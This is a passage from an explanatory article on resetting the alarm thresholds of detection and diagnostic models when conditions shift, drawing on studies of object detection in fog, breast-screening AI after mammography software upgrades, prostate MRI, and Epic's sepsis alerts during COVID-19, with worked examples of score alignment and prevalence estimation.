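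In the DAWN fog images, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were real, so the threshold was too strict. Taylor and colleagues plan to test recalibration for each condition and to add a guaranteed miss rate to the new rule.

### Choosing groups and recognising them on the road

Each group needs its own labelled images. Under the formula above, a 20% limit requires at least four images even if the detector misses nothing. But even at a threshold of 0.001, the detector missed 11–18% of the objects. If it misses 18%, a 20% limit requires at least 40 images. No number of images is enough to meet a 10% limit.

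The number of groups also grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, day and night, and three object sizes make 24 groups, and a new version of the detector may need new thresholds for all of them. Setting a separate threshold for each class is even harder when a dataset has only 23 buses in fog.

Correcting scores for size is easier than correcting them for weather because the software can read size from the predicted box. But *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) found that correcting for box size made little difference to two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them. The correction also tended to help larger and more accurate detectors less.

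When data is scarce, recalibrating scores with smooth curves can work better than sorting detections into separate groups. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) recalibrates scores using each box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. Dividing these four quantities and the score into three ranges each gives 243 groups. Fitted curves, which share data across all sizes and positions, worked better than these groups.

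Weather thresholds also require the car to know what the weather is. Taylor and colleagues used the datasets' weather labels because their attempts to estimate the weather from the camera alone did not isolate fog. Simple image measurements can mislead, as Sezgin and colleagues found in the test hall, where fog made the images brighter and increased their contrast, probably the opposite of what a designer would expect. They built a monitor that combines sharpness, brightness and contrast to rate the camera's performance as good, moderate or poor. This rating may be more useful for setting a threshold than the name of the weather, because "fog" can mean a visibility of 8 metres or 600.

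An imperfect weather estimator can still be useful if engineers group the calibration images by its output instead of by the true weather. The guarantee then applies to all images the estimator labels as fog, including those it mislabels, as long as it keeps making the same kinds of mistakes on the road.

Such a guarantee doesn't cover conditions missing from the calibration data, and recalibrating on unrepresentative images can make calibration worse. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression for a COCO detector on photographs from another dataset, the detector's calibration error on COCO rose from 12.8% to 14.2%. Fitting it on COCO photographs reduced the error to 1.3%.

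If the car's software can't identify the current conditions, it could use the lowest of the thresholds for the plausible conditions. This would reduce misses, but using the night threshold on a clear day would cause many avoidable false alarms. Radar could help remove them. In the test hall, radar detected the approaching car in every condition, although heavy rain also produced false radar detections up to about 11 metres away. The software could accept a low-scoring camera box only if radar detects something in the same place, but it might then miss a pedestrian with a weak radar echo.

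## Breast-screening AI after equipment changes and at new sites

A mammography detector may process the same kind of image for years, until a clinic replaces its X-ray machine or upgrades the machine's software. The number of alarms can then rise suddenly, even though neither the women being screened nor the AI has changed.

In the UK's breast-screening programme, women between about 50 and 70 have a mammogram every three years, with two X-ray views of each breast. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers make the final decision, which is called arbitration. Some centres also use arbitration whenever either reader wants a recall. The recall rate is the share of women recalled. Several companies have developed AI systems that could replace one of the two readers. An alarm from such a system is a recommendation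 to recall the woman.

### The software upgrade in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019 in a regional Scottish screening programme. Mia's maker, Kheiron, had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines but had never evaluated it on the machine used there, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. At the company's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service.

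The AUC was 0.95, so the model ranked screens well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local screens with known outcomes, and the company chose a new threshold of 0.2938. At that setting, the recall rate still jumped partway through the period on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, according to information stored with the images. The monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards.

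The upgrade had no such effect on the first human reader, whose sensitivity was 85.4% before it and 87.9% after, and whose specificity stayed at about 95%. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) attributes Mia's jump to a change in sharpness that people could hardly see.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The table shows the results on the 45,444 mammograms that the company had not used to set the thresholds.

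| Reader | Women recalled | Recall rate | Screen-detected cancers found, of 303 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, standard threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds produced about 16,000 fewer false alarms but detected 21 fewer cancers, or about one fewer cancer for every 760 false alarms avoided. The comparison with the human reader slightly favours the human, because the 303 cancers are the ones that human screening had found. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women with interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after readers have cleared the mammogram.

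A single, higher threshold could also have brought the overall recall rate down to 13%, but it would have been too strict for images taken before the upgrade and too lenient for those taken after it. When the scores of two groups have shifted relative to each other, a healthy woman in one group can outscore a woman with cancer in the other, even if the ranking within each group is excellent. Separate thresholds correct for this shift, so the detector can find more cancers at the same overall recall rate.

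### One threshold for each machine

Aberdeen had five machines of one model, but a national programme has far more variety. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each running two to seven versions of the control software, for a total of 36 combinations. Clinics can also choose how the machine processes its images, and one screening unit seemed to have its own processing settings. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others up to 150%.

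Using labelled cases to set a threshold for every combination would be slow. The Aberdeen calibration used 200 confirmed cancers. At the local rate of about eight per 1,000 women, a programme would have to screen 25,000 women on each combination to find that many, and some of the software would be obsolete by then. The Aberdeen researchers had this problem on a small scale, with so few cancers after the upgrade that they had to supply Kheiron with 35 more from one of the machines.

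Some settings also vary from one woman to the next on the same machine. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines 28,278 American mammograms, using a combination of the 11 best models from a public competition. An increase of one standard deviation in X-ray exposure was associated with a 4.5 percentage point drop in the combined model's specificity, but had no detectable effect on radiologists. Greater breast compression was associated with a 1.3 point drop in the radiologists' specificity, but had no detectable effect on the AI. These are only associations, adjusted for several clinical factors, but they suggest that a clinic can't rely on its radiologists to notice when a change has affected the AI.

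*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared a single threshold with a separate one for each of the three kinds of machine used in a Swiss programme. The commercial AI, ProFound, scores each mammogram from 0 to 100.

| Machine | Share flagged at a common threshold of 23 | Sensitivity | Machine's own threshold | Share flagged | Sensitivity |
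|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |
| All three | 18.6% | 83.8% | – | 12.7% | 85.4% |

With separate thresholds, the AI flagged almost a third fewer mammograms and found two more of the 130 cancers.

Blum and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. By the Gaussian model's formula for weighing errors, the threshold with the highest index minimises the expected harm only if a missed cancer is (1−π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence. With 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, that ratio is about 173. A programme that weighs the two errors differently should use a different threshold.

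Blum and colleagues judged that the AI still performed poorly on the Philips machine with its own threshold, and they think some programmes may have to stop using the AI on certain machines. On the Philips machine, the AI found 77% of the cancers, while human double reading had found 94%. That gap is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that the AI ranks Philips images badly. At its own threshold, the AI flagged a smaller share of mammograms on the Philips machine than on the other two, so a lower threshold might have found more cancers with an acceptable number of extra false alarms. Youden's index was 0.69 for Philips, 0.75 for Siemens and 0.74 for GE. The Philips figures are also based on only 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%. All the separate thresholds probably look somewhat better than they are, because Blum and colleagues chose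 and tested them on the same women.

They also point out that separate thresholds can mislead radiologists, who often read images from several machines in one sitting. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine, but on the Siemens machine it was well below the threshold. A radiologist who didn't know this could dismiss a real finding because of its low score. Rescaling the scores so that they mean the same thing on every machine would avoid the problem.

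### Matching scores without labels

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a way to rescale scores that needs no diagnoses. Several of them worked for Kheiron, which has an obvious interest in a cheap repair. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, works as follows:

1. Take the scores from the reference scanner, the one on which the developers set the threshold.
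2. Collect scores for recent images from the new scanner. Nobody has to know which of the women have cancer.
3. For each new score, find the share of the new scanner's scores that lie below it. Replace it with the reference score that has the same share below it, using straight lines to fill the gaps between known points.
4. Compare the converted score with the old threshold.

Suppose three points describe each scanner's scores:

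| Share of scores below this value | Reference scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

On the reference scanner, the threshold of 0.40 is a quarter of the way from 0.30 to 0.70, so 92.25% of scores lie below it and the detector flags 7.75% of images. On the new scanner, 0.40 is two thirds of the way from 0.20 to 0.50, so only about 76.7% of scores lie below it and the detector flags 23.3% of images, about three times the share flagged on the reference scanner.

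Alignment converts a new score of 0.50 to 0.30 and a new score of 0.80 to 0.70. It interpolates linearly between them, so 0.56 becomes 0.38, which is below the threshold of 0.40, while 0.60 becomes 0.43 and triggers an alarm. A new score of 0.575 converts to exactly 0.40. Since 92.25% of the new scanner's scores lie below 0.575, the detector again flags 7.75% of images.

For a yes-or-no decision, alignment has the same effect as raising the threshold on the new scanner to 0.575, the value that flags the same share of images as before. Alignment also keeps the scores' old meaning for anyone who reads them directly. On the new scanner that Roschewitz and colleagues examined most closely, the average gap between scores and actual cancer rates fell from 0.29 to 0.14 after alignment, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner.

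To test the method, they trained an ordinary image classifier on British mammograms. They set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equals specificity on images from a Hologic scanner, and applied it to images from three other manufacturers' scanners. For each new scanner, they fitted the conversion on images from 1,000 women and tested it on images from 2,500 others, repeating this 500 times with different random selections.

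| New scanner | Youden's index before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The improvement on the Hungarian scanner is large. The slight declines on the other two are much smaller than the variation between repetitions, which had a standard deviation of about 0.02. The old threshold was also wrong on those two scanners, because sensitivity and specificity had moved apart, and alignment brought them back together. Youden's index changes little with this kind of error because, near its maximum, a gain in sensitivity almost cancels the loss in specificity.

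The method needs little data. Images from 250 women on the new scanner were enough for stable results if the reference set was large. With images from 500 women, a reference set of 1,000 was enough. Many screening sites see 500 women within days. A sample of that size includes only about five women with cancer, so it provides very little information about their scores, although it describes the scores of healthy women well.

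Roschewitz and colleagues also imitated a software upgrade like the one in Aberdeen by sharpening the images partway through a simulated year of screening. Sensitivity and specificity diverged immediately. They refitted the conversion every week on images from about 500 women screened in the previous two weeks, and the balance soon returned. This scheme always has a short delay, because in the first week after an upgrade the previous two weeks contain only old images. A clinic that knows the date of an upgrade could avoid mixing old and new images by starting a fresh sample that day.

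### When the women have changed too

Score alignment corrects for every change in the scores as if the equipment had caused it. If cancer is more common at the new site, alignment will remove some of the extra alarms that the additional cancers should cause.

Suppose 80 of 10,000 women in a screening programme have cancer. The detector finds 72 of them and raises false alarms on 496 (5%) of the healthy women, for a total of 568 alarms. Another clinic uses the same detector and the same model of scanner for women with symptoms, and 800 of its 10,000 patients have cancer. Without adjustment, the detector would find 720 cancers and raise 460 false alarms. Alignment would limit it to 568 alarms. Even if every alarm were correct, the clinic would miss 232 cancers, instead of the 80 it would miss without alignment.

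Smaller changes in the number of cancers do much less harm. If the number doubled, to 160, the detector should raise 636 alarms, and alignment would remove 68 of them. In the Gaussian model, about two of those 68 would be cancers, because nearly all the women with scores just above the threshold are healthy. In the experiment itself, the share of images that came from a breast with cancer differed modestly, from 2.5% in the reference set to 1.8% or 1.9% on the new scanners.

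Alignment can also fail to preserve sensitivity when the new site has a different mix of healthy women. Suppose cancer is as common as before, but more of the healthy women have harmless lumps that resemble tumours, and the old threshold gives a false positive rate of 8%. The detector would then raise 866 alarms. Alignment would raise the threshold until only 568 were left, and the detector would miss some cancers that the old threshold would have caught. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments might still want to limit alarms in this way.

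Roschewitz and colleagues state the assumption and consider it reasonable in screening, where programmes know roughly how common cancer is and sites with similar populations have similar rates. If the new prevalence is different but known, they suggest resampling the reference set to match it. Estimating an unknown prevalence requires other methods. If nobody knows why the scores have changed, they advise against automatic recalibration. They also recommend monitoring patients' ages and other characteristics, and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that staff can look for other causes.

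This works well for national screening but less well for hospitals that receive patients by referral. Resampling the reference set by cancer status also wouldn't help in the example with the harmless lumps, because the clinic's healthy women differ from those in the reference set. The clinic would have to know about the lumps and match the reference set on them too.

### A prostate detector in three collections of scans

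Alignment rescales the scores without changing their order, so it can't improve the ranking. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that it will work less well if the AUC has dropped, and figures from a prostate cancer detector suggest that even a moderate drop can make alignment useless.

*Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* (Netzer, Eith and colleagues, 2023) applied a network trained on 806 MRI examinations from Heidelberg, without retraining, to 250 other examinations from Heidelberg, 250 from Düsseldorf and 140 from a public dataset. All the scanners came from one manufacturer. About half the men in each group had a clinically significant cancer, so differences in prevalence can't explain the results.

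For each group, Netzer and colleagues found the threshold that gave a sensitivity of at least 90%, then applied it to the other groups. They analysed the Düsseldorf men twice. Some of these men had two versions of a scan that measures how freely water moves through tissue, and the researchers gave preference to a different version in each analysis. The table shows the sensitivity for every combination.

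| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Heidelberg | Düsseldorf, first version preferred | Düsseldorf, second version preferred | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 0.18 | 91% | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| Düsseldorf, first version | 0.12 | 93% | 90% | 86% | 87% |
| Düsseldorf, second version | 0.08 | 95% | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| Public dataset | 0.11 | 94% | 90% | 86% | 91% |

A threshold meant to detect 90% of cancers had a sensitivity of 74% to 97% on other data. With the Heidelberg threshold, changing the preferred version of one scan lowered sensitivity from 83% to 74% in the same men, while the AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. This is surprising because the second version is the type of scan on which the network had trained. Evidently, images of the same type as the training images can still need a new threshold.

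Each group had only 70 to 125 men with cancer, so a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. That could explain some of the smaller differences in the table, but not a drop to 74%.

A new threshold restores the sensitivity but causes more false alarms. At 90% sensitivity, specificity was 71% in Heidelberg, 50% in Düsseldorf and 49% on the public dataset. The AUCs were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.82, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. A hospital that checked only the AUC might therefore conclude that the detector had transferred well, even though half of the healthy men would get a false alarm, compared with 29% in Heidelberg.

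Netzer and colleagues didn't try alignment, but their figures show that it would have left the threshold roughly where it was, or raised it slightly. If half the men have cancer, the Heidelberg threshold flags 60% of examinations in Heidelberg and almost 62% in Düsseldorf. But the threshold needed to be lowered from 0.18 to 0.12. In Düsseldorf, more men with cancer scored below the threshold and more men without cancer scored above it. These changes cancelled out in the total number of alarms, so only examinations with known diagnoses could have revealed the problem.

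### Setting a local threshold before launch

The alternative is to collect labelled cases at each site before the detector goes into use. Google did this for its mammography system, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes. The company chose the threshold for each of two London screening centres using 10,000 cases from that centre, and said it would do the same before clinical use at any centre in the national programme.

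A sample of 10,000 cases gives a much more precise estimate of the recall rate than of the sensitivity. If the system recalls 6.5% of the women, the margin of error is half a percentage point. But if screening finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, the sample contains only about 80 of them, and a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. Longer follow-up adds interval cancers and those found at the next round three years later, but by then the centre may have new machines.

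The best threshold also depends on what happens after the AI's decision. One of the centres sent a case to arbitration only if the two readers disagreed, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. Replacing the second reader with the AI raised the share of cases sent to arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4% at the first centre, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the second. The AI's sensitivity and specificity were very similar at the two centres, so the difference came from their arbitration rules.

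Arbitration can also cancel the benefit of a low threshold, which catches more early cancers only if the arbitration panel upholds the extra flags. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 past cases. Before arbitration, the first human reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the women who later developed interval cancers. After arbitration, only 9% of these women would have been recalled. The panels correctly dismissed 74% of the AI's false recalls, but they also dismissed 93 cancers that it had flagged. In almost half of the dismissed cancers with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place.

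### Steering by the recall rate in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show how long such a local threshold can last. They first tested Google's system on mammograms, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five English screening services, using a separate threshold for each service. The system recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. It found 54% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 44% for the reader.

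They then ran the system live at two London services, on 9,266 women screened between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it affect their care. The thresholds had been set using each service's data from around 2016 and were now much too low.

| Recall rate | Service 1, AI | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, AI | Service 2, first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
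| After the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data, which suggests that the system still ranked breasts correctly but its old threshold no longer suited the scores. That AUC counts only cancers that the readers found at the time or within three months, so it can't show whether the system had become worse at finding early cancers, which had been its main advantage.

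New equipment was one likely cause. Even in the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened with the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Aberdeen, compared with 6.3% of those screened with an older Hologic model. Kelly and colleagues also mention differences in the women screened and in the human readers, who had become more reluctant to recall, especially at service 2.

The team had planned for a threshold reset. Because diagnoses take months to arrive, they used the recall rate as a substitute. After about two weeks, they compared the AI with the first reader at each service and looked for a threshold that would keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. They then changed the threshold, left the model as it was and began another period of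 monitoring.

The AI's recall rate ended up exactly two percentage points above the first reader's at service 1 and more than five points above at service 2. If the team applied the rule to the first weeks' data, the recall rate at service 2 should have been no more than about 7.3% with the new threshold, but over the following weeks it was 10%. With 3,726 women in that second period, the margin of error is about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The second period also had more cancer, but cancers made up less than 1% of all cases and can't account for the gap either. Something else about the women or the images probably changed between the two periods.

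Kelly and colleagues report that the recall rates of both the AI and the readers varied widely from week to week. Some of this variation would occur by chance. The smaller service contributed roughly 350 women a week, so if its true recall rate were 10%, the weekly figure would usually fall between 7% and 13%. It also had only 23 screen-detected cancers in the whole test, or two or three a week, far too few to monitor sensitivity. A clinic that reset its threshold after every bad week would mostly be reacting to chance variation.

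The recall rate is useful because it is available immediately, but it doesn't show whether the right women are being recalled. A system that picked 6.7% of women at random would have met the target at service 1 and missed about 93% of the cancers. Matching the first reader's recall rate also makes the AI follow that reader's habits. If the readers become stricter, the AI does too, whether or not the readers are right. Like alignment, this method depends on separate evidence that the AI's ranking is still good, and in London that evidence came three months later.

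A higher threshold might also miss small tumours first, as it does with small earthquakes and small synaptic events. The available results are mildly reassuring. In the older data, Google's system compared well with human readers for tumours of every size, and its advantage was greatest between 20 and 30 millimetres. In Aberdeen, Mia with its new thresholds found 91% of tumours smaller than 15 millimetres and 94% of larger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the Aberdeen figures include only tumours that human readers had found. Neither study compared tumour sizes before and after a reset, so the 21 cancers that Mia no longer detected may have been mostly small.

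### Reusing old thresholds in Aberdeen

Screening services can't always recalibrate when they should. In 2023, de Vries, Lip and colleagues tested a newer version of Mia at the Aberdeen centre, this time in routine screening (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). Because of the earlier trouble, the centre paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study. But the machines were already running software version 1.10, and Kheiron recommended a new calibration before the study started. The team had no time for one, and the approvals would have been difficult to get, so they reused thresholds derived from the 2016–2019 images.

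Mia recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the newer machine software may explain the increase. With 10,889 women, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. Cancer was also more common, at 9.7 cases per 1,000 women rather than 8.0, but that could account for at most 0.2 percentage points of the increase. The version of Mia had changed too, so the effect of the machine software alone is unknown.

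The higher recall rate did little damage because Mia couldn't recall anyone by itself. Two human readers examined every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's results. If they decided against a recall but Mia had flagged the mammogram for one, a panel of senior readers reviewed the case. The panel reviewed 1,345 cases and dismissed 1,290, most often because an earlier mammogram showed that nothing had changed, a comparison Mia couldn't make. Nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

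The panel recalled the other 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. That raised the number of cancers found by about 10%. De Vries and colleagues also calculated that, at a stricter threshold, the panel would have had 896 cases to review instead of 1,345 and would have found 10 of the 11 cancers.

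## Sepsis alerts when the patient population changes

In March 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within a few weeks, whereas a breast-screening centre can usually expect next month's women to resemble last month's.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals watch for it with a model from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software. The original version is a form of logistic regression that gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 or more raised an alert. A hospital committee had picked that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

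### The alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts there and at other hospitals in four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

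| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients from the count. But even if none of those patients had ever triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would amount to only 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The cancellations therefore don't explain the other 410 alerts a day. Between the second and third weeks after the first case, the number of patients hardly changed while alerts rose by almost a third.

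### More sepsis or more false alarms

Alerts may have increased because more patients had sepsis, or because COVID-19 gave patients without sepsis the fevers and other signs that raise the score. The number of alerts fits both explanations equally well, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose 5% of patients had sepsis before the pandemic, and the alert flagged 80% of them and 5.7% of everyone else.

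| | Before | More sepsis | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,634 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 5.7% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,363 |
| Correct alerts per day | 406 | 1,062 | 265 |
| Precision | 43% | 78% | 19% |

Nurses should trust the alert more than before if sepsis became more common, but much less if false alarms did. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts don't show which happened.

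In a letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. The letter gives no error rates, though.

There is also good evidence that true sepsis increased. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined records from five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found that 28.2% of stays with a positive COVID-19 test involved sepsis caused by the virus. If a third of a hospital's patients had COVID-19, and the rest had sepsis as often as in the example, the prevalence of sepsis would rise from 5% to about 13%. That would account for roughly half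 of the example's increase in alerts, so both explanations are probably partly right.

The answer also depends on what the alert is for. A patient whose organs are failing because of a virus has sepsis by the usual definition, but the routine that follows an alert at many hospitals is designed for bacterial infections, so a correct alert can still prompt the wrong treatment. It can also come when nobody is able to respond. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both the count and the letter, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that even well-resourced hospitals can handle only so many alerts. Pausing the model was therefore defensible whichever explanation was right.

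A new disease doesn't always worsen a model's performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* monitored a blood culture prediction model for a year from October 2021. The model had not been trained on COVID-19 patients, but its AUC stayed around 0.78 and its scores stayed well calibrated in data that included 328 of them.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

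If sepsis has become more common and nothing else has changed, a short formula gives the new meaning of every score. A patient's odds of sepsis are the odds for patients in general, multiplied by how many times likelier that patient's results are with sepsis than without it. A pure change in prevalence affects only the first factor. For an old prevalence π and a new prevalence π′, the hospital therefore multiplies each patient's odds by

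[π′/(1−π′)] · [(1−π)/π].

Suppose sepsis prevalence rises from 5% to 15%. The odds of sepsis at a given score are then multiplied by (0.15/0.85) × (0.95/0.05), or about 3.35. A calibrated score of 0.10 means odds of 0.111, which become 0.373, so the patient's risk is now about 27%. To alert for everyone with a true risk of at least 10%, the hospital has to lower the threshold on the old scores from 0.10 to about 0.032.

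So under the formula, a hospital should send more alerts during an outbreak, when staff have the least time for them. A hospital that keeps the threshold at 0.10 in effect ignores risks below 27%. By the cost rule, this is right only if a false alarm has become 3.35 times as costly relative to a missed case. That is possible in an overcrowded hospital, but someone should make that judgment deliberately.

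The formula needs calibrated scores, and Epic's scores are not calibrated. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 from the newer version does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital would first have to convert the scores into probabilities using data from past patients whose outcomes it knows.

Knowing the new prevalence isn't enough to determine the correction either. Tasche shows that many different rescalings make the average score match the new prevalence. Multiplying every score by the same constant is one example, but it can push high scores above 1. The odds formula is correct only if septic and non-septic patients each look as they did before.

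### Estimating the prevalence without diagnoses

During an outbreak, nobody knows the new prevalence yet. Two methods estimate it from the model's outputs on current patients.

Suppose a model gives only two scores, high and low. On 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom had sepsis, it gave the high score to 40 of the septic patients and 95 of the others. A high score meant a risk of 40/135, or 30%, and a low score meant a risk of 10/865, or 1.2%. It now gives the high score to 205 of 1,000 new patients.

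Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between correcting the scores and estimating the prevalence:

1. Start with the old prevalence, 5%.
2. Correct every new patient's score for the current estimate of prevalence, using the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next estimate.
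4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the first average is 7.0%, because more patients than usual have the high score. Correcting the scores for a prevalence of 7.0% raises them all, so the next average is 9.0%. The estimates then rise to 10.8%, 12.1% and 13.1%, and eventually settle at 15%.

The confusion-matrix method needs a single step. The model gave the high score to 80% of septic patients and 10% of the others. If those rates still hold, the share of patients with a high score is 0.8π′ + 0.1(1−π′). Setting this equal to 0.205 gives

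π′ = (0.205 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.15.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this older idea for modern classifiers. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained in summer, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. If it catches half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other patients, which would fit the summer figures, the true prevalence in January is about 9.9%, nearly twice the share flagged.

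The two methods give the same result in the two-score example, but generally they don't. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the first as a form of maximum likelihood and the second as a way of matching averages. The first uses the whole range of scores but needs them to be reasonably well calibrated. The second works even with badly calibrated scores if the detector's error rates are known.

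Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on three medical datasets. They trained networks on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, then tested them on data in which 20% of patients had the disease.

| Dataset | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% |
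| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% |

Even a rough estimate of prevalence improved the decisions. In a simulation where prevalence hadn't changed, the correction made decisions very slightly worse, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first using a statistical test to check for a change.

A weak detector makes the confusion-matrix estimate of prevalence very unstable, because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. Kamran and colleagues' figures imply that the original Epic model flagged 38% of patients with sepsis before they met the criteria for it, and about 23% of other patients. Because these rates differ by only 15 percentage points, an error of one point in the share of patients flagged would move the estimated prevalence by more than six points.

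### When the patients' features have changed too

Both methods attribute any unexpected rise in scores to a rise in prevalence. Suppose sepsis prevalence stays at 5%, but a new virus gives more patients a fever and the false positive rate in the two-score example rises from 10% to 17.4%. The model again gives the high score to 205 of 1,000 patients, and both methods again estimate a prevalence of 15%.

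In this case, the correction makes the scores less accurate. Patients with a high score used to have a 30% risk of sepsis. Now 40 of the 205 patients with a high score have sepsis, or about 20%, but the software would raise the estimated risk to 59%. A hospital that followed the formula would also lower its threshold, which would add still more false alarms.

The alignment method for mammograms would make the opposite mistake with the same jump in sepsis alerts, treating none of the increase as disease.

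A hospital that has the full range of scores can check for signs that something other than the prevalence of sepsis has changed. If only prevalence has changed, the new score distribution must be a mixture of the old distributions for septic and non-septic patients. If no mixture fits, something else has changed. A good fit is only weak evidence that prevalence alone has changed, because feverish patients without sepsis may score much like septic ones, and a rise in their number could look like a rise in sepsis.

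Once diagnoses are available, the AUC offers another check on whether only the prevalence has changed. Tasche notes that such a change leaves the AUC the same, so a real change in AUC rules that explanation out. Prevalence alone doesn't explain the differences between hospitals either. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the original Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Adjusting for the local prevalence would not correct this drop in performance.

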